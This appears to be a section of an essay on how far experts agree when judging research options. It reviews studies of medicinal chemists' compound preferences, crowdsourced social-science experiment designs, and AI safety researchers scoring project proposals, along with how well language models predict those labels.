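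These explanations fit Stephen Turner's view that competent people build up different habits from different experience. They also suggest that how much chemists agree should depend on the question. Kutchukian and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chemists agreed more about how easy a compound would be to make than about how drug-like it was. This evidence is uncertain, though, because the range Kutchukian and colleagues give for drug-likeness, 0.40 to 0.56, is the same as one that Ertl and Schuffenhauer report for ease of synthesis.

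### The reasons chemists gave

Kutchukian and colleagues also compared the chemists' choices with their explanations. For each chemist, they trained two kinds of statistical model to predict which fragments the chemist had accepted. The models could use 14 types of information, including size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. The team then looked for the few types that predicted the choices best.

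To predict each chemist's choices, one kind of model needed an average of 2.1 types of information and the other needed 1.6. In a questionnaire after the survey, the chemists reported using an average of 8.1. The two kinds of model used largely the same types, but neither set matched the chemists' reports better than chance. One chemist listed several properties as important but left out size, which was the best predictor of that chemist's choices. A model could also predict the choices of another chemist, who reported sometimes trusting a "gut feeling".

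Two chemists can accurately give the same reason for their choices and still choose opposite fragments. The arrangement of rings was the best single predictor of choices for eight chemists, but they didn't all like the same arrangements. One favored fragments with one or two separate rings and disliked certain structures of three fused rings, while another had the opposite preferences.

The chemists probably knew more about their own choices than the gap between 8 reported criteria and 2 predictive ones suggests. Novartis had already removed fragments with unsuitable properties or undesirable groups, so a chemist might check every fragment for such groups and never find one. Her check would then not help predict her choices. The models may also have missed weaker criteria. Kutchukian and colleagues found that their method could recover at least four criteria from simulated chemists, but these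 made errors on only 5% of fragments and would have repeated about 90% of their verdicts. A similarity of 0.52 means that a real chemist who accepted half the fragments would repeat only about two-thirds of her verdicts, which makes minor criteria harder to detect.

These objections don't explain how someone could overlook the main predictor of their own choices. The simplest reading is that some chemists didn't know what was driving their choices, though size may have stood in for something else they had noticed, such as whether a compound had enough places to attach new groups.

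### Whether to ask for reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by guessing at a plausible cause. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it mattered.

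Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people clearly can report their reasons accurately sometimes, and that the useful question is when. A shopper who makes one choice can't notice an effect that appears only across many shoppers, but a chemist who judges thousands of fragments has a better chance of noticing her own habits. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to as they work, but are less reliable when they explain themselves afterwards, as the Novartis questionnaire asked chemists to do. Before judging the first batch, one chemist had written down a list of features, mostly about rings, and kept it as a reminder. Those features did show up in that chemist's choices.

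Asking for reasons can also change the choice. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people think of the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then adjust their preferences to fit. The same could happen to a chemist who finds "too greasy" easier to write down than a vaguer worry. But unlike the students, chemists have years of practice discussing what they are judging.

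Later research doesn't support a general rule against asking experts about their reasoning. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, while asking them to explain themselves usually improved their performance. Kutchukian and colleagues cite research suggesting that unconscious thought is especially good at complex decisions, but a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no such advantage.

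None of these psychologists studied researchers choosing experiments, so a developer collecting labels should test the effect directly, by asking for reasons on a random half of the items and checking whether the choices differ between the halves. Raters could also record each choice before explaining it, so that the explanation can't alter that choice, though it might still influence later ones. *MolVE*, a web platform for reviewing AI-designed molecules, already collects both choices and reasons. Chemists mark each molecule "Prioritize", "Borderline" or "Do Not Prioritize", and can flag problems such as poor solubility and add comments. With enough of these records, someone could check whether the problems a chemist flags predict her verdicts on new molecules.

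### Learning a score from pairs

A model can learn from chemists' choices even if their explanations are wrong. According to Chemistry World, Natasja Brooijmans, one of Kutchukian's co-authors, hoped that predicting chemists' choices would save them from looking through thousands of molecules. Choung and colleagues later trained a model for this purpose. In their main study, 35 chemists made over 5,000 choices between pairs of compounds. The team showed each pair to only one chemist and treated all 35 as a single source of labels.

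The team released the model as MolSkill. Software turns each molecule into a list of numbers, including counts of small structural patterns and standard chemical properties, and a neural network turns that list into a single score. The difference between two molecules' scores gives the predicted probability that a chemist will prefer one to the other. Training adjusts the network so that the choices the chemists actually made become more probable.

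Chemists only choose between two compounds at a time, and the network infers scores from their choices. If one chemist prefers compound A to B and another prefers B to C, the network can fit both choices by scoring A highest and C lowest. It will then predict that chemists would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Chess ratings work similarly, predicting results from the difference between two players' ratings. A chess player has to play many games to get a reliable rating, but the network calculates a compound's score from its structure, so it can score compounds that no chemist has judged.

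After every 1,000 answers, the team sent the chemists the new pairs on which the model's predictions were least certain. The team also limited how often similar compounds appeared, so that the answers covered a wide range of chemistry.

Choung and colleagues tested the model on choices it had not seen and measured its performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.6 after training on 1,000 pairs and more than 0.74 after 5,000, and was still improving when the study ended. On the pairs from the trial rounds it scored about 0.75, which under common statistical assumptions corresponds to predicting about 68% of choices correctly. Chemists in those rounds agreed with each other on 66% to 70% of pairs, so the model predicted a chemist's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would have.

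This is a good result for a model that sees only two structures, and it shows that a model can learn some unstated judgment from chemists' choices. But the model learned the group's general preferences and could not represent how one chemist consistently differs from the rest. The main test also held out pairs of compounds rather than raters, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict the choices of a new rater, such as a chemist at another company.

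### What the score added to known measures

Chemists already had formulas for properties they care about. The best known is QED, which estimates how closely a molecule's basic properties resemble those of existing drugs. If the model had only rediscovered QED, the 5,000 choices would have been wasted. Choung and colleagues compared the model's scores with a long list of standard measures. The strongest correlation was with QED, and none was above 0.4, so no single measure accounts for more than 16% of the variation in the scores.

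Choung and colleagues call the scores "orthogonal" to existing measures, which is too strong. The network's inputs included many standard properties, and several combined might explain much more of the variation in scores than any one does. The team had also removed compounds with very high or very low QED before the study, which would tend to weaken the correlation between QED and the scores. Still, the result shows that no single familiar measure could replace the chemists' choices.

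Some of the difference seems to lie in how features combine. Choung and colleagues looked at compounds that the model had scored badly but that had passed Novartis's rules, which filter out compounds containing particular problematic groups of atoms. Several of these compounds seemed to have more general problems, such as being too complex, or being both floppy and crowded with features. The team thought it would be difficult to write explicit rules for such cases. However, they picked and judged these examples themselves.

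The score sorted ordinary compounds fairly well but became less reliable as a target for optimization. When the team used it to guide a program that generates new molecules, the first improvements looked reasonable. Once the program went past the range of scores in the original data, it began to produce odd and even impossible molecules, so the team had to limit the optimization. DeepSeek had a similar problem with the step-scoring reward models it tried.

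### Later uses of chemists' choices

In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025), Mirza, Alampara and colleagues gave 1,000 of the Novartis pairs to general-purpose language models. The models often did no better than guessing, although the best of them beat human chemists on a broad set of chemistry questions. Knowing a lot of chemistry evidently didn't give them the Novartis chemists' preferences. The models, which included OpenAI's o1-preview, dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The maximum possible score was also well below 100%, since the chemists repeated only about 80% of their own choices in the trial rounds.

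*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports much better predictions from a model that learns preferences to guide a search for drug candidates. Its task was easier in at least two ways. The model used only four properties of each compound, including how strongly it binds the target and how long it lasts in the body. The expert comparisons also came from rankings. If an expert ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so a model can often infer the answer to a test pair from its training pairs. Choung and colleagues collected each choice separately, so their chemists could contradict themselves and each other.

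Other researchers have begun to use MolSkill as a substitute for chemists. The method *E-GuARD* detects compounds that give misleading results by interfering with laboratory tests. It generates new molecules to train on and uses MolSkill to choose the ones experts would find most desirable. No chemist reviews those choices, so any bias the 35 Novartis chemists shared could affect which molecules E-GuARD learns from.

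### Predicting choices and finding drugs

None of the three studies followed the compounds to see whether the chemists had chosen well. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that relying on one or two criteria could be an advantage, because simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones. They acknowledge that testing this would require a measure of each compound's success.

Choung and colleagues showed that their score separates approved drugs from molecules a computer generated by systematically combining atoms, and does so better than QED. But the approved drugs were also much larger than the generated molecules, and for very small molecules both measures did little better than chance. The chemists had also spent their careers around successful drugs, so they may have preferred compounds that looked familiar, which is different from being able to pick the next drug from a list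 of plausible candidates.

A real choice also depends on facts that two drawings don't show. *The Chemical Imitation Game* argues that an experienced chemist considers whether a compound is affordable to make, whether its mechanism makes biological sense and whether the company could patent it. Choung and colleagues also say that a real decision would normally use test results. A chemist who prefers the compound on the left might change her mind after learning that the one on the right binds ten times more strongly.

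Lowe offers metformin as an example of what chemists' taste can miss. This small, odd-looking molecule, full of nitrogen atoms, has treated millions of patients, but he has no doubt that he would cross it off a list of hits if he didn't already know what it was. A model that predicted his choices perfectly would therefore reject it too.

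## Research teams designing tests of the same hypothesis

The chemists chose among compounds they were given, but a researcher deciding what to run next usually has to think of the options too. Two large social science projects show how much competent researchers differ when they do this. In each, the organizers gave many teams the same question, and every team designed an experiment without seeing the others' designs. The organizers then randomly assigned participants to the designs, so lasting differences in the results came from the designs and not from the participants.

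This is close to asking many experts which experiment they would run, but the teams were just starting and had no earlier results to respond to. The projects therefore measure how teams choose a study design, which is only part of judging the next research step.

### Five hypotheses and 64 designs

In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) examined five hypotheses, each supported by an unpublished study. One was that people trust negotiators less after an extreme opening offer, and another was that people admit to having automatic negative associations with stereotyped groups. Fifteen teams took part, with up to 13 working on each hypothesis. Teams designing new studies received a neutral version of each question, so they didn't know which answer the original researchers expected. There were 64 designs, including the original studies. About 7,500 people completed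 the studies online, and the organizers then repeated them with another 7,500.

For four of the five hypotheses, at least one design gave a statistically significant result in the predicted direction and another gave a significant result in the opposite direction. In the repeat, this happened for three of the five. The researchers expressed effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means that two groups' averages differ by half the usual spread among individuals. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the effects ran from −0.37 to 0.26.

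Chance explains little of this. In the first round, it accounted for 1% to 24% of the variation among designs for the same hypothesis. Like the chemists' preferences, the differences between designs mostly persisted when checked again. The effects of the 64 designs had a correlation of 0.92 between the two rounds, although part of that reflects differences between hypotheses.

Two designs for testing the hypothesis about automatic associations show how such differences can arise. Participants in the original study said whether they agreed with statements such as that they "sometimes have prejudiced feelings" they can't prevent. Another team asked people to rate their automatic associations with several groups, from negative to positive, and subtracted the ratings of minority groups from those of majority groups. Someone who occasionally has an unkind thought about every group would agree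 with the original statement but show no difference between groups in their ratings. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that the original study lacked a comparison group, and that words like "sometimes" may have encouraged people to agree.

The organizers replicated all five original results when they re-ran the original designs, but the full set of designs gave no overall support to three of the five hypotheses. A researcher who kept repeating one of those three studies would have become more and more confident in a hypothesis that other reasonable tests didn't support. Similarly, running the recipe in our example with more seeds can establish that it really scores 68, but not why.

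Landy and colleagues also looked for research "flair", meaning that some researchers are better than others at getting results. They found no sign of it. The team leaders ranged from doctoral students to professors with tens of thousands of citations, but knowing which team had designed a study didn't help predict the size of its effect. This is only weak evidence against research taste, because taste should help a team design an informative test, and an informative test of a false hypothesis shows little or no effect.

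### Forty-five tests of one question

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams to design experiments testing whether competition affects moral behavior. They received 95 designs, picked 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams delivered. Each design compared a group that competed with a group that didn't. The experiments had to run online in 15 minutes or less, pay participants real money and avoid deceiving them. About 400 people completed each one.

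In one design, people solved as many puzzles as they could in five minutes and reported their own scores. Everyone received £0.10 for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. In the competition group, people earned another £0.70 if they claimed to have solved more puzzles than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured immoral behavior by how far people exaggerated their scores.

Another design separated the contest from the moral choice. People first moved sliders on a screen to their midpoints. In the competition group, the person who completed the most sliders among each 25 people won £10. The control group received nothing for this task. Everyone then chose how to split £0.50 between themselves and charity.

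Both are reasonable tests of the question, but they could easily give different answers, because competition might make people lie more without making them less generous. The designs also leave different alternative explanations open. In the puzzle experiment, the competition group had more to gain by lying, so extra lying might be a response to the money and not to the rivalry. The slider experiment avoids this problem because donating less can't help anyone win. But only the competition group could earn anything from the sliders, so the prospect of a prize might have changed how people felt about the £0.50. A third team awarded symbolic medals instead of money, but only the competition group learned how well they had done, so the feedback itself might have affected their behavior.

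On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, with an effect of −0.086. Seven of the 45 designs showed a harmful effect at the 5% significance level, two showed a beneficial one, and 36 showed neither. Some of this variation is sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who took part in each experiment. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, averaged 0.108. Huber and colleagues estimate that the designs' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about 1.6 times the average standard error. If those true effects follow a bell curve, about three designs in ten would show competition improving moral behavior even with unlimited participants.

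One objection is that "moral behavior" is so vague that the teams were answering different questions. Huber and colleagues point out that published studies also use one specific design to answer a broad question. In one well-known experiment, people could give up money to save a mouse's life. The researchers asked whether market interaction erodes moral values, rather than whether one kind of auction makes people more willing to kill a mouse.

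A more specific question doesn't guarantee similar results either. The hypothesis about extreme offers concerns one behavior, but its results varied more than those for any other hypothesis Landy and colleagues tested, perhaps because each team had to decide how extreme an offer to use. Still, "why did this run score 68?" has a more definite answer than "does competition affect moral behavior?", so tests of the first question may be less likely to contradict each other.

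### Measurement, rival explanations and habit

Teams can choose different designs for at least three reasons. They may measure the same concept in different ways, want to rule out different rival explanations, or use methods that they know and can run cheaply.

Differences in measurement are the easiest to see. Huber and colleagues sorted the 45 designs by what they counted as moral behavior. Twenty-three measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four fitted none of these categories. Two teams picked at random would have used the same kind of measure about a third of the time. A participant's moral behavior could affect who won in 26 designs but not in the other 19, so two random teams would have matched on this half the time. The result of the competition affected participants' pay in 35 designs, so two random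 teams would have matched on this about 65% of the time.

These figures can't be turned into a useful kappa, even though they resemble agreement rates, because observed and chance agreement are the same when there is only one question. To find out whether teams agree on when a cheating game is the right choice, researchers would have to give them several questions and sort all their designs in the same way.

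The three features that Huber and colleagues recorded explained at most 6.4% of the variation in true effects. Measurement may still matter, because the categories were broad and 45 designs are too few to detect modest differences between them. Two cheating games can also differ in how much a lie pays or how likely a liar is to feel observed.

Rival explanations are harder to study, because a design shows which explanations it excludes but not which ones the team was worried about. The team that put its contest before the donation may have wanted to make sure that keeping the money couldn't help anyone win, or it may have had a slider task left over from an earlier project. A label on the finished design would be the same in either case, but a model that learns from it has a reason to copy the design in similar situations only if the team was worried about a rival explanation.

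A team's habitual choice of method can also reflect a theory. Landy and colleagues cite an argument that psychologists who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it depends on reasoning use complicated dilemmas. Each group then tends to find evidence for its own view. The effect sizes in the two projects can't show how common this is, because a team with a favorite method could still get a large effect for one hypothesis and a small one for another.

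Convenience may have mattered less than usual, because both projects required short online studies. Landy and colleagues think such limits made the designs more alike. But the teams in the competition project had to program their own experiments, which gave them a reason to choose something easy to build. Organizers could test the effect of convenience by offering to build any design for a random half of the teams. If those teams chose noticeably different designs than the other half did, convenience had been influencing the choices. Organizers could also ask each team beforehand which rival explanation worried it most, then see whether the team changed its design after learning that someone had already ruled that explanation out.

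### Different analyses of the same data

Researchers also make different choices when they analyze the same data. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test, and no two teams analyzed the scans in the same way.

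Researchers who analyze data differently can still reach the same conclusion. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups and individuals analyzed the same near-infrared brain imaging data. At least 80% reached the same conclusion on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

It is also hard to tell which choices cause results to differ. Huber and colleagues describe a project by Nate Breznau and colleagues in which the recorded differences between teams' analyses explained only 2.6% of the variation in their results. Breznau and colleagues then simulated 2,304 analyses from 23 recorded choices. Those choices completely determined each simulated result, but a statistical model that used them explained at most 16% of the variation, because it couldn't capture how the effect of one choice depended on the others.

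This is a problem for labels that judge one choice at a time, because a verdict on either the removal or the repeat means little without a record of the team's earlier choices.

### Choosing one design without rejecting another

When three researchers each propose a different experiment, each may consider the other two experiments sensible or think they would waste a day. Only the second case is a real dispute, but a record of the researchers' first choices looks the same in both.

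In the competition project, before anyone collected data, each team rated ten other teams' designs from 0 to 10 for how informative a test they would provide. The average rating was 6.0, and the standard deviation of the designs' averages was 1.0, so most of those averages were probably between 5 and 7. Teams generally didn't dismiss the designs they saw, though they had all chosen something else themselves. They didn't rate their own designs on the same scale, so it is unclear whether they thought theirs were better or just one good option among several. It is also unclear from the averages whether raters agreed, since a design with an average of 6 might have received ten sixes, or five nines and five threes.

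Outside scientists rated the designs in the earlier project on a similar scale, and 18 of the 64 averaged below 5, so apparently competent teams do sometimes choose designs that their colleagues think poorly of. But Landy and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis without these 18 designs, so weak designs don't explain most of the disagreement. In the competition project, ratings did not predict the size or direction of a design's effect. The evidence that true effects varied was weaker among the better-rated half of the designs than among the rest, so the raters may have noticed something useful.

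None of this shows whether the ratings were correct. Nobody knows the true effect of competition on moral behavior, so the experimenters' regress that Collins described applies here too.

Researchers may also accept other designs too readily because they underestimate how much the choice matters. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict the effect of each of the 64 designs. The average predictions correlated with the results at 0.71. Part of this correlation came from knowing which hypotheses were likely to hold up, but the scientists could also predict, to some extent, which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis. However, the average predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.10, compared with 0.56 for the results. Uncertain predictions should vary less than results, but with a correlation of 0.71, the most accurate ones would have varied about four times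 as much as these did.

Researchers also have a positive reason to accept a design they wouldn't have chosen, because different designs can complement each other. *Two Challenges to “Embodied Cognition” Research And How to Overcome Them* treats the designs in the 2020 project as conceptual replications, which test the same idea by different methods. It recommends combining these with direct replications, which repeat a method exactly. A direct replication shows whether a result is reliable, while a conceptual one shows whether it depends on the method.

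Estimates from the competition project show how much using several designs can reduce error. Suppose researchers can recruit 1,600 participants and want to estimate the average effect across reasonable designs. If they put everyone into one randomly chosen design, the sampling error falls to about 0.054, but the uncertainty from the choice of design (0.169) remains, so the total is √(0.054² + 0.169²), or about 0.18. If they run four designs with 400 participants each, the total is about 0.10. In this situation, it would be a mistake to ask experts which of the four designs is correct and discard the rest.

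When a team can run only one experiment next, somebody has to decide which comes first, but the conflict may be smaller than it appears. In our example, the repeat takes eight hours on a graphics processor and the data check takes two hours of a person's time, so the team can start the repeat and read the data while it runs. If two experts had to pick one or the other for a preference pair, their answers would record a disagreement even though both could have what they want.

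Developers could avoid this by asking labelers which step they would take first and whether taking the other one first would be a mistake. If six out of ten experts prefer the repeat but all ten would accept either step, a model shouldn't learn to avoid the data check. But if the six think checking the data at this point is a waste of time, the same vote reflects a disagreement about research, and the developer has a reason to find out who is right.

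### Asking for the next experiment

Neither project asked researchers to respond to a result. A 1999 study by the psychologists Christian Schunn and John Anderson came closer. They asked psychologists and undergraduates to find out why people remember material better when they spread out their study. Participants designed an experiment in a computer simulation, saw its results and could then design another. Schunn and Anderson wanted to see which skills depend on knowing the field, so they included some psychologists who specialized in memory and some who didn't. The study wasn't designed to measure how often two memory experts would run the same experiment next. Participants who designed different first experiments also saw different results, so their later choices weren't responses to the same result.

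To measure agreement directly, researchers would have to stop a project at one point and show several experts the same record. Trehan and Chopra did something similar for the direction of follow-up work, but they supplied the two options. A researcher could give 20 experts the code, settings and training curves from the run that scored 68, and ask each one privately what to run next. The researcher could then show every expert the other proposals and ask which ones would be a mistake.

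The agreement rate would depend on how the researcher sorted the proposals. Repeating the run with one new seed or with five could count as the same step or as different ones. Huber and colleagues say that no two of their 45 designs represented competition and moral behavior in exactly the same way, so by that strict standard the teams never agreed. When moral behavior was sorted into four broad categories, they agreed about a third of the time. The experts could help settle the sorting by saying which result of each experiment would change their next decision. If one new seed and five new seeds would lead them to the same decision, the two proposals can reasonably share a category.

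## Safety researchers comparing research proposals

The social scientists designed their own studies, but developers who want labels usually ask experts to judge someone else's work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The study measured agreement at each stage, so its results show how discussion affects labels and what happens when developers keep only the labels that experts feel sure about.

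Each proposal describes a whole project that nobody has started. The study therefore measures one part of research taste, the ability to judge which projects are worth starting. It doesn't measure judgment about the next step in a project, because the researchers had no results to respond to.

### How the researchers scored proposals

The Anthropic Fellows Program gives pairs of fellows four months to complete a safety project. Baig and colleagues took 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the program and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have inspired them. One question was why defenses that score well in tests still fail against new attacks. The model then drafted 80 proposals for each question, and a partly automated selection process cut these to three, favoring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The final set had 45 questions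 and 135 proposals, each under 300 words and divided into a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher revised their own scores without having to reach a consensus. For five questions, researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal.

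Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who were held-out raters whose verdicts had not produced the label. Agreement between partners would be a poor test of a label because partners influence each other.

### Agreement before and after discussion

For two proposals written for the same question, the one a researcher gives the higher overall score counts as that researcher's preference. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one.

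| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Kappa | Agreement after discussion | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 0.12 | 46% | −0.08 |
| Medium | 49% | −0.02 | 42% | −0.16 |
| Strong | 59% | 0.18 | 68% | 0.36 |
| All labels | 53% | 0.06 | 49% | −0.02 |

Overall, the researchers agreed with the other pair about as often as expected by chance, and discussion didn't change that. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence labels, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion.

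Baig and colleagues summarize the improvement as 15 percentage points, from 53% to 68%, but this compares all the labels before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. Keeping only the confident labels would have raised the figure by six points before discussion, and the other nine points came after it.

That nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Without ties, only 58 strong-confidence comparisons remain, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. One researcher made 30 of those comparisons, with an agreement rate of 62%, barely above the 59% for all the scores that researcher had given alone. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion had a combined rate of about 75%, but on only 28 comparisons.

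If discussion had only evened out random errors, averaging the partners' original scores should have worked just as well. Baig and colleagues tried this and got 57%, no better than the 59% for confident labels before discussion. This suggests that partners learned something from each other, or at least found out which of their own opinions they could defend against objections. But the 57% comes from 44 comparisons, so it is also weak evidence.

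Low agreement limits what anyone can learn from the labels. Suppose each pair of proposals has a majority view, and each researcher independently sides with it 62% of the time. Two researchers would agree on 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of pairs, which matches the agreement rate among the researchers working alone. A model that correctly predicted the majority view on every pair would match only 62% of one researcher's labels, and a small test could hardly distinguish it from random guessing.

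Baig and colleagues compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones in a separate round, without discussion or confidence ratings. Researchers preferred each kind about half the time. But they agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split doesn't show that the proposals were equally good.

### Choosing 92 pairs

To make the benchmark's labels more reliable, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, and only if that researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. They call that researcher's preference the gold label. Because everyone used the same scale, they could also pair proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more possible pairs.

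Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, but left only 18 of the 58 comparisons. For proposals on different questions, it raised agreement from 64% to 79%. The filters left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the gold labels (kappa 0.54). Often no held-out rater had scored both proposals, because different people had worked on the two questions. They therefore take each proposal's score from a randomly chosen held-out rater, possibly a different one for each proposal, and check which score is higher.

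Differences in strictness can distort this comparison. Suppose a strict rater would give proposals A and B scores of 2 and 1, while a lenient rater would give them 4 and 3. Both prefer A. But if A's score comes from the strict rater and B's from the lenient one, B scores higher, 3 to 2. Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional estimate, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and find 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.66. This estimate is probably higher partly because it removes differences in strictness, but the two estimates also cover different pairs, and each has a margin of error of about ten points.

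Both figures may somewhat overstate agreement on new pairs, because Baig and colleagues used the same data to check that their filters improved agreement. Four proposals also still appear ten times each, so if everyone can see that one of them is unusually good or bad, that judgment yields ten easy pairs. Without these four proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70% (kappa 0.40).

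Each gold label also reflects only one person's judgment. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. Most of the held-out raters agreed with the gold label on 63 pairs, and on 13 they were split or had no clear preference. On the remaining 16, most disagreed with the gold label, so a model that agrees with them is marked wrong.

### What the filter leaves out

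With a two-point gap, the weaker proposal in a pair can score at most 3. The benchmark never includes a choice between proposals that scored 4 and 5, although a program with more good proposals than places has to make that choice. In our example, the same kind of filter might keep a choice between repeating the run and doubling the size of the model. It would probably discard the choice the team has to make, which is among the repeat, the removal and the data check.

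Confidence is also an imperfect sign of expertise. A specialist who knows how often a method fails may report medium confidence, while a newcomer who has seen it work once reports strong confidence, so the filter would keep the newcomer's label and drop the specialist's.

Contested pairs can be the ones where good judgment is most valuable. An expert who agrees with everyone else that a method will work adds little, but one who correctly doubts it could save the team four months. Removing contested pairs makes sense for a test that needs reliable answers, but a model trained on the remaining pairs would learn which proposals confident researchers consider clearly better, not where they disagree.

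### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share | What a better procedure could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different expectations about what experiments would show | 23% | Use specialists, who may still disagree |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Set the weights in advance, which imposes an answer |
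| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Check understanding before scoring |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Give everyone the same summary of it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Edit the proposal first |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clarify the instruction or hide the question |
| Other | 19% | Depends on the cause |

Misreading, unfamiliarity with prior work, confusing text and unclear relevance account for 37% of the disagreements. A developer could remove most of these disagreements without changing anyone's research taste. Differences in what experts expect and how they weight the criteria account for another 44%, and these are harder to remove because they are part of the judgment itself. A developer could tell everyone to weight novelty at 30%, but the resulting agreement would show only that the experts had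 followed the instruction.

Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 summarized the discussions, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement to one of them. Baig and colleagues say they reviewed all the AI-assisted work, but they don't report how often a person would have chosen the same category. Some disagreements also have more than one cause. In one discussion, two researchers differed in how much they valued novelty and in which earlier work they knew. One favored a simple study of whether jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. She saw it as a natural first step and hadn't come across earlier papers on it. Her partner cited related research, thought the study lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Both kept their original rankings, although she gave the two proposals the same score.

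The figures for misreading are also hard to reconcile with the agreement rates. If misreading caused 17% of all disagreements and discussion corrected every case, overall agreement should have risen from 53% to about 61%, but it fell slightly. Discussion may have introduced new errors or left many old ones in place, or the model may have classified too many disagreements as misreading.

Experts looking at the run that scored 68 could disagree for the same reasons. One may expect scores to vary by four points between seeds, while another expects one point. One may want the quickest repair, while another cares more about learning whether the new components work. If one of them has overlooked a line in the log, a colleague can point it out in a minute, but to settle the disagreement about seeds, someone has to measure how much the scores vary.

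### How well models predicted the labels

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Only Fable 5 scored above the range expected from guessing, and it did so narrowly.

Even that result is less impressive given how many models were tested. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores covered almost the same range.

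Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation to reason, which is better evidence that it wasn't just guessing. It showed a similar gain, from 46% to 58%, when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both tests. But both tests used the same proposals and labels, so the second gain is only partly independent evidence.

Most models did better when shown the researchers' scoring instructions. Fable 5's score, for example, rose from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of researchers' scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. A ten-point difference is only about nine pairs, so some of these changes may be luck.

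Models often used the examples to learn a particular researcher's habits, such as rarely scoring above 3 or liking concrete security measurements. Because two people supplied most of the gold labels, learning these habits could raise a model's score without improving its judgment of research. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of their main test because the models seemed to draw crude rules from them.

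The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions to focus on the quality of the idea. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs written for the same question. But there were only 18 such pairs, so the average gain was about three correct answers per model.

Baig and colleagues compare the models' best score with the 77% estimated for human researchers. The humans had an advantage because the held-out raters had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. A model could still score above 77%. Two researchers who each side with the majority 87% of the time will agree with each other on about 77% of pairs, but a model that always predicted the majority view would score 87%.

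### Reviewers with more time and more evidence

The researchers' low agreement may not be due to haste, although they had only about ten minutes per proposal. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found similar disagreement among reviewers who took an average of 32 minutes. The 79 reviewers, all experts in natural language processing, judged ideas written by people and by a model. To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly divided each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance, even though the measure leaves out the middling ideas.

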